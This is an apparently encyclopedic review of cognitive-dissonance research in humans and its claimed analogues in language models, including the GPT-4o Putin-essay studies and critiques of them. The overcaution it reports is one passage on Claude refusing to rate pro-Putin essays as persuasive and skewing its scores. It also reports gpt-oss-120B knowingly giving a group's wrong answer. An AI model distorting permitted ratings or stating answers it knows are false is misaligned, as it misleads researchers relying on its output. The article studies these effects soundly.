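# Self-justification and cognitive-dissonance effects in language models

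## Self-justification in people and the experiments that measure it

Self-justification means changing a judgement, or producing reasons, so that one's own past action looks right. For example, someone who has argued in public for an unpopular policy comes to dislike it less, and someone who has taken one of two jobs remembers the other as worse than it was. Psychologists have studied such shifts since the 1950s, mostly under the heading of cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's name for the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs or acting against one's beliefs. Festinger thought this discomfort pushes people to change one of the things in conflict. Because they can't change a past action, they tend to change the belief.

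Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also make judgements after producing related text, and researchers have begun to ask whether the earlier text shifts the later judgement in a similar way. A model could show this pattern without anything like discomfort behind it. A functional analogue is behaviour in a model that matches a human behaviour, with no claim that the cause or any feeling is the same. To judge whether the behaviours match, we need to know what people do, and the human evidence is less settled than its prominence in textbooks suggests.

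### One dollar or twenty

In an induced-compliance experiment, the experimenter leads people to argue for or do something and then measures their attitude to it. The best-known example is Festinger and Carlsmith's *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959). Male students at Stanford University spent half an hour repeatedly filling and emptying a tray of twelve spools, and another half hour giving 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then falsely told them that a student hired to tell some subjects beforehand that the tasks were fun could not come that day, and offered some of them one dollar and others twenty to fill in. Those who agreed went into the next room and told a young woman, who was secretly working for the experimenters, that the tasks had been enjoyable. A control group did the tasks but was not asked to speak to her.

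Afterwards, an interviewer asked the students to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely interesting). The interviewer did not know which group each student was in and seemed to be running a separate survey for the psychology department. The control group's average rating was −0.45. The twenty-dollar group's was only slightly higher, at −0.05, while the one-dollar group's was +1.35.

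Festinger's theory predicts this. The amount of dissonance depends on D / (D + C), where D is the sum of everything a person knows that clashes with the act and C is the sum of everything they know that fits with it. In an example with invented numbers, the dullness of the tasks contributes 4 to D. If a dollar adds 1 to C, the ratio is 4/5, or 0.8. If twenty dollars adds 12, the ratio drops to 4/16, or 0.25. The well-paid student has little dissonance to resolve because the money is a good reason for the lie. Without that reason, the easiest thing for the badly paid student to change is their opinion of the tasks.

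Festinger and Carlsmith also tested a rival explanation, that the one-dollar students had argued harder and so persuaded themselves. They recorded the conversations and had raters score them without knowing how much each student had been paid. The twenty-dollar students scored slightly higher on all five scales, so extra effort does not explain the result. The sample is a weaker part of the study. Only 20 students remained in each group after the experimenters discarded 11 of the original 71, and seven of those 11 came from the one-dollar group, including two who had told the woman that the tasks were really boring. People who refuse to tell the lie may well be the ones whose opinions would have changed least. The differences were significant only at the .02 and .03 levels, so including a few more such people could have affected the result.

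### Liking what one has chosen

People can also come to rate an option or answer more highly because they chose it, with no new evidence. This is called choice-supportive bias. Brehm's *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956) reported the first experiment on it, now called the free-choice paradigm. Women studying at the University of Minnesota rated eight products, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on an eight-point scale. Each then chose between two of the products as payment, and later rated all eight again with the products out of sight.

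Brehm expected close choices to produce more dissonance than easy ones, because a rejected object that is nearly as good has more merits to regret. When a woman's first ratings of the two objects were within about a point and a half of each other, her rating of the chosen one later rose by 0.26 and her rating of the rejected one fell by 0.66, widening the gap by 0.92. When the first ratings were two or three points apart, the gap widened by 0.62. This difference between close and easy choices was not statistically significant, but it was significant among women who read a short report on both objects between the two ratings, for whom the gap widened by 0.79 after close choices and 0.11 after easy ones. Thirty women who received a product as a gift did not rate it more highly afterward, which counts against ownership alone as the cause.

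Memory also tends to favour the option a person chose. In *Misremembrance of Options Past*, Mather, Shafir and Johnson asked people who had made a choice which features had belonged to which option. Participants assigned more of the good features to the option they had chosen, sometimes wrongly, and sometimes assigned more of the bad features to the option they had rejected. In *Memory attributions for choices*, Henkel and Mather falsely reminded some participants that they had chosen an option they had in fact turned down. These participants' memories favoured the option they believed they had chosen. Preferences also seem to respond to false beliefs about a choice. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes a study that tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. Those who thought they had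 chosen Greece began to like Greece more.

### Competing explanations

Festinger argued that the student paid one dollar felt uncomfortable because "the tasks were dull" conflicted with "I said they were fun," and that thinking better of the tasks relieved the discomfort. Three later psychologists accepted the finding but explained it differently.

Elliot Aronson's self-consistency theory narrows the conflict to one between a person's behavior and their self-concept. On this view, the student is troubled because he sees himself as honest but has just misled a stranger for a dollar. Someone who expected no better of himself would have little to resolve. Claude Steele argued that the threat is to a person's general sense of worth, so something unrelated to the lie can restore it. In his self-affirmation experiments, people who first had a chance to affirm a value they cared about showed much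 less attitude change, or none.

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory explains these results without assuming any internal conflict. Bem argued that people often have poor access to the causes of their own behaviour and work out their attitudes much as an onlooker would. A student who recalls calling the tasks fun for a trivial sum concludes that they must have been tolerable. A student paid twenty dollars can attribute the statement to the money, and so concludes nothing about the tasks.

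Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) note in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* that these accounts often make indistinguishable predictions in the classic experiments. A rating that changes after an act is compatible with all four. People report discomfort and physiological measures detect it, which is evidence against Bem's account. Telling the accounts apart matters a good deal for language models because Bem's is the one that needs no feelings. It requires only a system that can read what it did and infer an attitude from it.

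Cushman asks why a mind would work this way at all. Saying that people rationalise to reduce dissonance is like saying that they eat because they are hungry, which is true but doesn't explain why hunger evolved. Rationalisation also seems harmful. Suppose you want a cookie, believe the cookies are in the kitchen, and walk into the living room. If you then decide that you never wanted a cookie, or that the cookies must be in the living room, you add a false belief to your original mistake.

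Cushman argues that much behaviour comes from instincts, habits and social norms rather than reasoning, and that evolution, reward and cultural selection have made these mostly useful. A woman recoils from a snake by instinct, without knowing that some snakes are venomous. If she then asks what belief would have made recoiling sensible, she arrives at "snakes are dangerous". The explanation is a fiction, because the belief did not cause the act, but the belief is true and she can use it elsewhere. Formally, this step resembles Bayesian inference from an action back to a belief. The credibility of a belief, given the act, is proportional to how likely the act would be if she held the belief, multiplied by how plausible the belief was beforehand. The second factor counts against beliefs that would explain the act but were implausible to begin with.

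The argument depends on the act carrying information that the person's reasoning lacks. An act that comes from a whim, an experimenter's trick or a plain mistake carries no such information, as in the cookie case. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020), a reply published in the same journal, objects that Cushman goes too far in holding that rationalisation is mostly right on average, since whether it helps depends heavily on the domain. Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, disputes how much there is to explain. Still, as Cushman argues, treating one's own past act as evidence can be reasonable, so a shift towards that act does not by itself show bias.

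### When a choice only reveals a preference

Brehm's design has a flaw that psychologists largely overlooked for half a century. In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen pointed out that a choice is also evidence of what the chooser already preferred, and that the standard calculation counts this evidence as a change of attitude.

Ratings of chosen and rejected objects can spread apart even when nobody's attitude changes. Suppose 100 people each rate a toaster and a radio at 6, but the ratings are imprecise, and 50 people actually value the toaster at 7 and the radio at 5, while the other 50 value them the other way round. Everyone picks the object they prefer. The second ratings happen to be accurate, so each person gives 7 to the chosen object and 5 to the rejected one. The experimenter sees the chosen object rise by one point and the rejected one fall by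 one point, a "spread" of two. The average toaster rating across all 100 people, regardless of what they chose, is 6 both times.

The same reasoning undoes a simpler test that Egan, Santos and Bloom ran on four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. A child who seems to like three things equally chooses A over B, and then chooses between the rejected B and the third item, C. If the first choice changed nothing, B should apparently win half the time. But three things can stand in six orders of preference, and taking A over B makes three of those unlikely. The orders left are A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B. Only one of them puts B above C, so B should win about one time in three with no change of mind at all. The children took B 37% of the time. (Cushman, a decade after the critique, still cites this experiment as showing that the effect begins early in life and extends to other primates.)

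Brehm had dropped 48 women who chose the object they had at first rated lower. He could not drop the corresponding women from the gift group, because they never revealed what they would have chosen. He reported that the omission made no difference, because the ratings of those 48 had, if anything, also moved in favour of their choice. On Chen and Risen's account, noise in the ratings would produce the same shift, because a woman who rates the radio higher and then takes the toaster probably liked the toaster more than her first rating showed.

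Chen and Risen then measured the problem directly. Eighty people ranked fifteen art prints and later ranked them again. Half chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth before the second ranking, and half chose after it. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places among those who had already chosen, and by 1.75 among those who had not yet chosen and did not know that they would. The difference was not significant. In a second study, 100 people knew for certain that they would receive the print they picked. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places among those who chose before the second ranking and by 0.94 among those who chose after it, so nearly half of the apparent effect was present before people had a choice to justify. The difference between the groups fell just short of significance (p = .06).

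Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem behind Chen and Risen's critique is incorrect as stated, although a more limited version holds. The spread before the choice was measured, however, so it does not depend on the theorem. Later researchers redesigned their experiments to account for it, and Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants. They found that choosing moved preferences by four-tenths of a standard deviation (d = 0.40), with no sign that unpublished failures explained the effect. The effect may not extend to every kind of decision, since *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021), a large preregistered online experiment, found none in decisions about risk. Choosing probably does change what people like, but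 the size of the change in Brehm's original data, or in any study without the correction, is a poor basis for comparison.

### Testing free choice in 39 laboratories

Induced compliance has held up less well. After Festinger and Carlsmith, researchers mostly varied participants' freedom to refuse instead of their payment. Every participant writes an essay against their own view, but the experimenter reminds some that they may refuse and simply tells the others to begin. Those who could have refused cannot attribute the essay to the experimenter, so they should feel more dissonance and change their attitude more. For decades, researchers treated a difference in attitude change between the high-choice and low-choice groups as evidence of dissonance.

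Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested that pattern in a far larger study than any before it. They modeled it on a 1983 experiment that had ten people in each group and found a very large effect (d = 2.40). They recruited 4,898 students through 39 laboratories in 19 countries and kept 3,822 in the main analysis. Most students in the two essay groups wrote arguments for raising their own university's tuition fees, under high or low choice. A third group, free to refuse like the high-choice group, proposed other topics for the university to look into.

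The manipulation worked: students felt much freer to decline under high choice than under low choice (6.50 against 4.44 on a nine-point scale). But it did not detectably change their attitudes. After writing the essay, average support for the fee rise was 2.60 under high choice and 2.66 under low choice (d = −0.03). The confidence interval, from −0.10 to 0.04, allows for only a tiny effect. Excluding students who had refused or ignored the instructions did not change this result, and the effect did not vary detectably between laboratories.

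Writing the essay did matter. Students who argued for the fee rise supported it somewhat more (d = 0.26) than the neutral group, whose support averaged 2.14. This difference could have several causes. Students who wrote against their own view reported more discomfort and conflict than the neutral group, which Festinger's theory predicts and Bem's does not require. But within the high-choice essay group, the students who felt worst were the least favourable to the fee rise, which is some evidence against the idea that discomfort drives the change. The essay writers may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments, an explanation that Festinger and Carlsmith had tried to exclude. Replying to critics for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers (2024) added that underpowered studies are common across the dissonance literature.

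People shift slightly towards a position they have just argued for, and whether they chose freely to argue it seems not to matter. One experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o found a larger shift under free choice, which fits the classic theory better than it fits the largest body of human data.

### Context and weights in a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To generate each chatbot reply, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process on the longer text.

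The context window is all the text that the model can take into account when it produces its next words. It holds any instructions from the developer, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies, and within a conversation those replies are input like the rest. Suppose that a model, asked to rate a rise in tuition fees from 1 to 9, usually answers 3. Ask it first for an essay in favour of the rise, and the essay is sitting in the context window when the request for a rating arrives. The answer might now be 5. Start a new conversation without the essay and the usual answer is 3 again, because the model itself is the same as before. (Some chatbots do carry "memories" between conversations, typically by putting stored text back into the context window.)

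An experimenter can return a language model to its state before a task, which a psychologist cannot do with a student who has finished the peg task. This offers a way around the problem Chen and Risen found, that people's choices reveal what they already preferred. The experimenter can toss a coin to decide whether to write into the conversation that the model chose the toaster or the radio. The recorded choice then carries no information about what the model preferred, so any later shift towards the chosen item must come from the record.

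Training, by contrast, changes the model's weights so that certain outputs become more likely, either by having the model imitate example texts or by rewarding outputs that score well. If developers trained the model on its essay in favour of higher fees, its rating might be 5 even in a new conversation without the essay in the context window. The shift would then affect every user of that model, and deleting the original conversation would not undo it.

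## Attitude change after a language model writes an essay

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) reports an induced-compliance experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had the model write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him. Its ratings moved a long way towards the side it had argued, and they moved further when the researchers had nominally let it choose the side. The preprint's title used the term "cognitive consistency", which Lehr and colleagues changed to "cognitive dissonance" when they published the work in PNAS in May 2025. Whether the results justify either term depends mostly on the effect of choice.

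### Essays about Putin

The researchers entered their prompts on the ChatGPT website in October 2024, with the memory feature switched off so that one conversation could not affect the next. Each conversation began with a request for an essay of about 600 words. The researchers said they were preparing materials for a future study and wanted essays that cast Putin as either a good or a bad leader. They told GPT-4o, "You can freely choose which type of essay to write," but said they already had a few essays on one side and needed more on the other. They steered GPT-4o towards a pro-Putin or an anti-Putin essay by changing which side they said they needed. Human dissonance studies often use the same method, encouraging people to take one side while leaving them with the impression that they could have taken the other. In the control conversations, GPT-4o wrote about the normal distribution.

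After the essay, the researchers announced an "unrelated task". They told GPT-4o not to base its answers on what it had just done, and to give its "true perceptions" of Putin from its broad knowledge of the world. This was meant to counter what psychologists call demand characteristics, which are cues that suggest what answer the experimenter wants. Someone who asks for a flattering essay about Putin may well like him, and a chatbot that tends to give answers its users like might therefore rate him favorably.

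GPT-4o then answered four questions on seven-point scales: how good a leader Putin is overall, how positive or negative he is for Russia, how effective his economic policies have been, and how visionary or short-sighted he is. To keep earlier answers from influencing later ones, the researchers recorded each answer and then used ChatGPT's edit function to replace the question with the next one. This removed the old question and answer from the context window, so each question directly followed the essay and the instruction to ignore it.

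GPT-4o's verbal and numerical ratings sometimes disagreed. For example, it would write that Putin fell between "slightly bad" and "somewhat bad", which is 2.5 on the scale, and then give him a 3.5. The team had not planned for this and decided afterwards to score the words and the numbers separately and average them. To combine the four questions, they expressed each answer as a number of standard deviations above or below that question's average, averaged the four results, and standardised again. A composite score of +1 therefore means one standard deviation above the average of the whole experiment, not one point on the seven-point scale.

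Study 1 had 150 conversations, 50 for each kind of essay. The composite averaged 1.04 after a pro-Putin essay, 0.00 after a control essay about statistics and −1.03 after an anti-Putin essay. Compared with the control group, the effect was d = 2.16 for the pro-Putin essay and d = 1.80 for the anti-Putin essay. On the original scale, GPT-4o rated Putin's overall leadership at 4.71 after the pro-Putin essay, 3.91 after the control essay and 3.17 after the anti-Putin essay. Its rating of his effect on Russia varied most, from 4.57 after the pro-Putin essay to 2.44 after the anti-Putin essay. It rated him about as visionary after the pro-Putin essay (5.16) as after the control essay (5.05), but less so after the anti-Putin essay (4.44).

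Lehr told the Harvard Gazette, in *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, that "statistically, these are enormous effects" compared with those in people. But Cohen's d is a poor way to make that comparison, because it divides the difference between two groups by the spread of answers within them, and fifty answers from one model vary much less than answers from fifty people. In the human replication by Vaidis and colleagues, students' attitudes shifted by 0.46 points after they wrote the essay, but d was only 0.26 because the students disagreed a lot with each other. GPT-4o's leadership rating rose by 0.80 points after a pro-Putin essay, which gave a d of 1.83. If its ratings had varied as much as the students' did, d would have been about 0.45.

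In one of the team's pilot studies, GPT-4o's ratings of Putin's effect on Russia differed by 2.4 points between pro-Putin and anti-Putin essays when it was ordered to write them, and by 2.9 points when it ostensibly chose which to write. That half-point increase raised d from 5.9 to 18.8 because nearly all the answers in the choice groups were identical. A shift of about a point on a seven-point scale after writing 600 words is still substantial, but it isn't many times larger than any seen in people, although comparing values of d would make it look that way.

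### Why the case rests on choice

Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that Study 1 alone shows little about self-justification, because a page of praise for Putin in the context window makes further praise more likely. They argue that this "context window effect" should be equally strong whether the model was ordered or invited to write the essay, since the praise is there either way. In classic dissonance theory, however, the freedom to refuse matters a great deal. They therefore reasoned that if GPT-4o's ratings moved further after an essay it had "chosen" to write, something besides the context window effect must have contributed.

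Study 2 tested this with 900 conversations, 150 in each of six groups. Half used the choice prompts from Study 1. In the other half, the researchers told GPT-4o that it "must" write the essay. The pro-Putin prompt, for example, ended with "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." GPT-4o's ratings of Putin had varied by day and account, perhaps because OpenAI was testing several versions at once, so the researchers ran the conversations in sets of six, one from each group, with each set on the same account and the same day.

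Ostensible choice widened the gap between the pro-Putin and anti-Putin groups from d = 3.23 to d = 4.18. The gap grew from 1.76 to 2.32 on the composite score, and from 1.04 to 1.39 points on the seven-point scale when averaged over the four questions. The essays still mattered more than the choice, since the composite gap without choice was about three-quarters as large as the gap with it.

The average ratings for each question are below. In each cell, the first number is from conversations without choice and the second is from conversations with choice.

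| Question | Pro-Putin essay | Control essay | Anti-Putin essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership | 4.22, 4.55 | 3.72, 3.83 | 3.24, 3.10 |
| Effect on Russia | 3.82, 4.37 | 2.86, 2.85 | 2.28, 2.29 |
| Economic effectiveness | 5.13, 5.18 | 4.33, 4.35 | 4.19, 3.92 |
| Vision | 5.19, 5.27 | 5.11, 5.18 | 4.48, 4.50 |

These numbers allow a closer test of dissonance theory, which predicts that an essay produces no dissonance if the writer already agrees with it, however freely they wrote it. After a control essay, GPT-4o rated Putin as slightly bad for Russia, and on this question choice strengthened the effect of pro-Putin essays but did not change the effect of anti-Putin essays. It rated his economic policies as slightly effective, and there choice strengthened only the effect of anti-Putin essays. The theory predicts both results. But GPT-4o also rated Putin as fairly visionary after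 a control essay, so choice should have strengthened the effect of anti-Putin essays on that question too, and it didn't. Nobody predicted this pattern in advance and four questions are not many, so I would treat it as suggestive at best.

The basic shift in ratings after an essay fits dissonance theory less well. GPT-4o already rated Putin as bad for Russia, yet writing an anti-Putin essay on command lowered its rating from 2.86 to 2.28. Because the essay agreed with the existing rating and was not optional, the model had no conflict to resolve or choice to justify. The essay's presence in the context window easily explains the drop.

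### How robust the choice effect is

Another possible explanation for the choice effect is that GPT-4o wrote better essays when it had more freedom, and that better essays moved its ratings further. To test this, Lehr and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin on how highly the writer seemed to think of Putin's leadership, how positively the essay portrayed him, how clear it was, and how satisfying it would be to someone who shared the writer's views. The team had wanted to ask directly how persuasive each essay was, but Claude would not rate pro-Putin essays as persuasive and gave them lower scores the more they praised him.

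The differences between chosen and commanded essays were small. Chosen pro-Putin essays were slightly more positive about him (6.41 against 6.28 out of seven), which could explain some of the larger shift under choice. But chosen anti-Putin essays were also slightly more positive about him (1.14 against 1.04), which should have made the shift smaller. Adjusting for all four ratings reduced the extra gap under choice only from 0.56 to 0.53 on the composite score.

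This makes essay quality an unlikely explanation, though the ratings were too coarse to exclude it. Average clarity, for example, was at least 6.87 out of seven in every group, which leaves little room to distinguish good essays from very good ones. A cleaner method would swap the essays, placing one that GPT-4o wrote under orders into a conversation that offers a choice, and vice versa, so that both groups rate Putin after reading the same text.

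The pilots are a better guide to how easily the effect appears. Three of the twelve found no clear effect of choice. Two of those three asked about Putin's leadership style, a question the team then left out of the main studies. The essays about the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and the Egyptian president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, which the *Gazette* reported as confirming the result, came from small pilots that the team ran before the main studies. The first Xi pilot, with 20 conversations per group, found no significant effect of choice. The second found one after the researchers added a step in which GPT-4o had to agree that it had, or had not, chosen freely. The El-Sisi pilot also used this step and found an effect of choice only for the favourable essays.

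Lehr and colleagues present the choice effect as surprising because being ordered or asked should make no difference to a machine. It did surprise them in the first pilot, but by the time they registered their plan for Study 2, they expected it and had chosen a version of the prompts that seemed to bring it out. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis looks best afterwards, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be with prompts that nobody had tuned.

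### An essay supplied by the user

In August 2025, PNAS published a critical letter by Cummins, Elson and Hussey, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They first object to treating context window effects as one possible explanation among several. Everything a model does in a conversation depends on the text in its context window, including the sentence offering a choice, so any effect of choice on the ratings is also a context window effect. They add that models often respond strongly to small and seemingly arbitrary changes in a prompt, and that nobody explains those responses by attributing something like a self to the model.

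I think this is right, but if every effect works through the context window, then pointing to the context window does not rule out a functional analogue of dissonance either. It matters which features of the text the model responds to, and whether the same features matter in people.

An experiment supports the second objection. If GPT-4o's ratings shift because it wrote the essay, they should not shift when someone else wrote it. Cummins and colleagues repeated Study 1 with essays that either GPT-4o wrote or the user pasted into the conversation. They ran it on the ChatGPT website, as in the original, and through OpenAI's API, which lets a program exchange messages with the model directly. In a third format, they put the whole conversation into a single block of text, with each part labelled as the user's or the model's. GPT-4o's view of Putin moved towards the essay's position in every version,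 including those where the user supplied the essay.

This is good evidence that the shift in Study 1 doesn't require the model to have written anything. A person may also be convinced by someone else's essay, but we would call that persuasion, not self-justification. The letter's claim that the shift occurred "independent of its author" goes a little further than its data. The critics found a shift in each condition, but they report no test of whether the shifts were the same size. If a user's essay moved the rating by half a point and the model's own essay moved it by a full point, the rating would shift in both conditions, but authorship would still matter. Authorship does seem to matter in at least one other task. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model's bias towards an earlier answer disappeared when the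 researchers attributed that answer to a different model.

The larger gap in the critique is that Study 1 does not vary choice, since every essay prompt in it offers one. Lehr and colleagues had already conceded that ordinary context effects might explain Study 1, and had based their argument on the difference between the choice and no-choice groups in Study 2. Cummins and colleagues did not repeat that comparison, so their experiment provides no evidence about it, though their first objection gives a reason to doubt that the difference means much.

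In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), the original team rejects the charge of treating GPT-4o as if it were human, since they had written that it mimics dissonance and that their results do not indicate sentience. They also say they have new data that "invalidate" the critics' evidence. That evidence concerns who wrote the essay, so data against it would need to show that the model's own essays move its ratings more than essays by others do. Such a result would still not explain why choice matters.

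The original paper claims more than mimicry in one place. Lehr and colleagues argue that if an agent's choice affects how far its attitudes move, then logically there must be an agent, at least as a point of reference. This doesn't follow from their experiment, which showed that changing some sentences in a prompt changed the ratings. Someone reading a story would probably guess that a character who volunteers to defend a politician likes the politician more than a character whose boss makes her do it. The reader can guess this without being the volunteer, and a model that has learned to continue human text could do the same for the "assistant" whose lines it is writing.

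### Choice or wording

The choice and no-choice prompts differ in more than whether they offer a choice. In the choice version, the researchers mention both kinds of essay, give a reason for wanting one of them, and ask for a case for Putin being "either a good or a bad leader". In the no-choice version, they give no reason, name the side they want three times, and finish by insisting, so the prompt reads more like an order than a polite request. According to D'Avenia and Basile (2025), several studies have found that minor changes to a prompt, or irrelevant details in it, can alter the opinions a model expresses. Any of these differences might have produced the choice effect.

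The tone of the prompt could plausibly affect the ratings in two ways, whether or not the model has a choice. After the essay, the researchers ask GPT-4o to set it aside and give its true view. If they have just insisted on a positive essay, it is obvious from the conversation that the essay was written to order, which may make it easier to disregard. Lehr and colleagues worried about the opposite effect, that an order would reveal more about what the user wanted to hear. This would inflate the shift in the no-choice group and hide some of the effect of choice.

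The team's last pilot, run through the API, added a second no-choice prompt in which the researchers told GPT-4o that it had been randomly assigned to one side. The gap between pro-Putin and anti-Putin ratings on the composite score was 1.25 after an order, 1.64 after random assignment and 2.15 after a choice. GPT-4o had no choice in either of the first two groups, yet the difference between them was about two-fifths of the difference between an order and a choice. With around 20 conversations per group, the difference between the two no-choice groups could be due to chance, and a rough calculation from the reported standard errors puts it just short of significance. The difference between random assignment and choice was significant (p = .02). So wording may explain part of the effect, but this pilot gives some reason to think it does not explain all of it.

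In some conversations in the same pilot, Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o after the essay whether it had chosen freely. Through the API, it often replied that it had not, even when they had offered it a choice. That answer was reasonable, since they had told it which essay they needed. They expected such denials to weaken the choice effect. But compared with an order, offering a choice widened the gap by 0.94 when they asked this question and by 0.91 when they didn't. If the effect depended on GPT-4o representing the essay as its own free choice, I would have expected the question to shrink it. The sample is too small to support a firm conclusion, but the result fits an explanation based on wording better than one based on perceived freedom.

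One experiment could largely settle whether the effect of choice comes from the wording of the instructions or from the model having chosen, and each team has already built half of it. Every conversation would contain the same pro-Putin or anti-Putin essay, preceded by instructions that offer a choice in half the conversations and give an order in the other half. The recipient of the instructions and writer of the essay would be either the model itself or another writer whose exchange the user has pasted in. Study 2 found that choice widened the gap by about 0.35 points on the seven-point scale. If choice widened the gap just as much for the other writer's essays, the wording would be responsible, because the model would have had no choice of its own to justify. If choice made a difference only for the model's own essays, the model would be responding to the fact that it had chosen, which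 is much closer to the human effect. Using several phrasings of each instruction, including a polite order and a brusque offer of a choice, would help ensure that the result did not depend on a phrase like "I insist".

Even the second outcome would not establish the cause. Bem's self-perception theory, which does not require discomfort, could also explain it. So could imitation of the psychology literature, since GPT-4o was presumably trained on accounts of many experiments in which free choice increases attitude change. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) investigates this kind of re-enactment with Asch's conformity experiment and four other classic designs. It is a little suspicious that GPT-4o behaved more like the textbook account than the students in the multilab replication did.

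### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of Study 2 on a model released in 2025 or 2026. This matters more than it would for a finding about people, because language models keep changing. Lehr and colleagues found a clear choice effect in their first two pilots but a weak one in the next two, and they thought an unannounced update to GPT-4o might be the reason.

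Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence, from newer models, for the basic effect of context. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, they asked models for their views, gave them a task, and then asked again. In one task, two models took opposite sides of a moral or safety question and debated it for ten rounds. This changed GPT-5's stated position 54.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4's 24.9%. In another, the models only read long political texts, up to 80,000 words, and their positions on political issues changed in 27.2% of cases for Grok 4, 18.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 13.5% for GPT-5. The reading task supports Cummins and colleagues, because the models wrote none of what they read. Neither task varied whether the models were given a choice.

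The closest later study to an induced-compliance test had a different result. Matyas and colleagues simulated Festinger and Carlsmith's boring task with Gemma 2, a Google model from 2024. In one run, the experimenter offered Gemma 2's character, Priya, five dollars to tell the next participant that she had enjoyed turning the pegs. The characters did not change their attitudes in any condition unless the researchers made the model work through a psychological theory step by step. In the version based on Festinger's theory, the model lists the character's attitudes and beliefs and checks whether they conflict with her behaviour. If it finds a serious conflict, it writes three ways to resolve it and picks the most plausible. The program then adds that resolution to the character's memory, which can affect what she does next.

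The researchers adjusted these simulations by hand until they reproduced the known human results, so the success of the scripted characters is weak evidence of what a model does unprompted. The failure of the unscripted ones is more informative, and suggests that GPT-4o's shift does not carry over to every model and every kind of induced compliance. It is hard to tell which difference matters, since Gemma 2 is a different model, it was playing a character with a personality and a past, and a short lie to Bob probably puts much less argument into the context window than a 600-word essay does.

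## Whether models re-enact experiments they have read about

GPT-4o's ratings of Putin moved further after an essay it had nominally chosen to write than after one it had been told to write, which matches the textbook account of dissonance in people. Language models' training data includes those textbooks and the papers behind them. A model that has learned the experiment's usual result could reproduce it without any general tendency to bring its attitudes into line with its actions. Researchers call this contamination, a term they also use when test answers appear in a model's training data.

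Models have learned a fair amount of psychology. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models without internet access the materials from published experiments and asked for the title of each paper. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the exact title for 29 of 175, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for 5. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires and found that models could recall the questions and how psychologists score them, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score.

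A model that knows an experiment may not copy its result. Wu and colleagues found no significant correlation between how close Gemini came to guessing a paper's title and how well its answers matched people's (r = 0.11). But few of the experiments in their study are likely to be as famous as Festinger and Carlsmith's, and a model may know a finding without being able to name the paper.

The older model GPT-3.5 matched human ratings almost perfectly (r = .95) on a published set of 464 moral scenarios. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small wording changes to 30 of them. People rated cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" at −2.94, where negative numbers mean immoral, but cutting it off "to shave him" at +0.48. GPT-4o-mini's rating barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. A newer or larger model might well handle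 the change better, but a close match with people on well-known items is still weak evidence about what a model will do with new ones.

### Naming the experiment

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, which the independent researcher Joy Bose published in September 2026, tests for re-enactment more directly. One of its experiments adapts Solomon Asch's conformity study. Asch's participants said which of three lines matched a reference line, after several people secretly working for him had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group on roughly 37% of these trials.

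Bose showed models a transcript in which five scripted participants agreed on a wrong answer, and varied two features of the prompt. Some prompts said that the model was taking part in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, while others presented a routine group task. Some used Asch's lines, while others asked for a match between strings of invented symbols. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights anyone can download, followed the group at these rates, with 120 trials in each cell:

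| Prompt | Asch's lines | Invented symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment not named | 0% | 0% |
| Experiment named | 83.3% | 39.2% |

The model had judged the lines correctly. In some transcripts it stated the correct answer and then wrote that it would follow the group. Two of Meta's Llama models conformed less than 1% of the time in all four versions.

On the line task, gpt-oss-120B did not conform at all until the prompt named the experiment, though anyone who has taken a psychology course would probably recognise the task without its name. Familiar materials were therefore not enough to set off a re-enactment in this model, although they roughly doubled the effect once the prompt included the name. The phrase "conformity experiment" might also have worked as a plain instruction to conform. Bose suggests separating these explanations by giving the task a wrong name, such as that of an unrelated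 study of number estimates, but did not run that test.

Llama 3.3 70B did conform when Bose both named the experiment and described the model as "warm, cooperative", and fond of group harmony. It followed the group on 46.2% of trials with lines but only 3.8% with symbols, which looks like recall of one particular experiment. (The Llama models also made more mistakes on the symbol task without any group present, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.)

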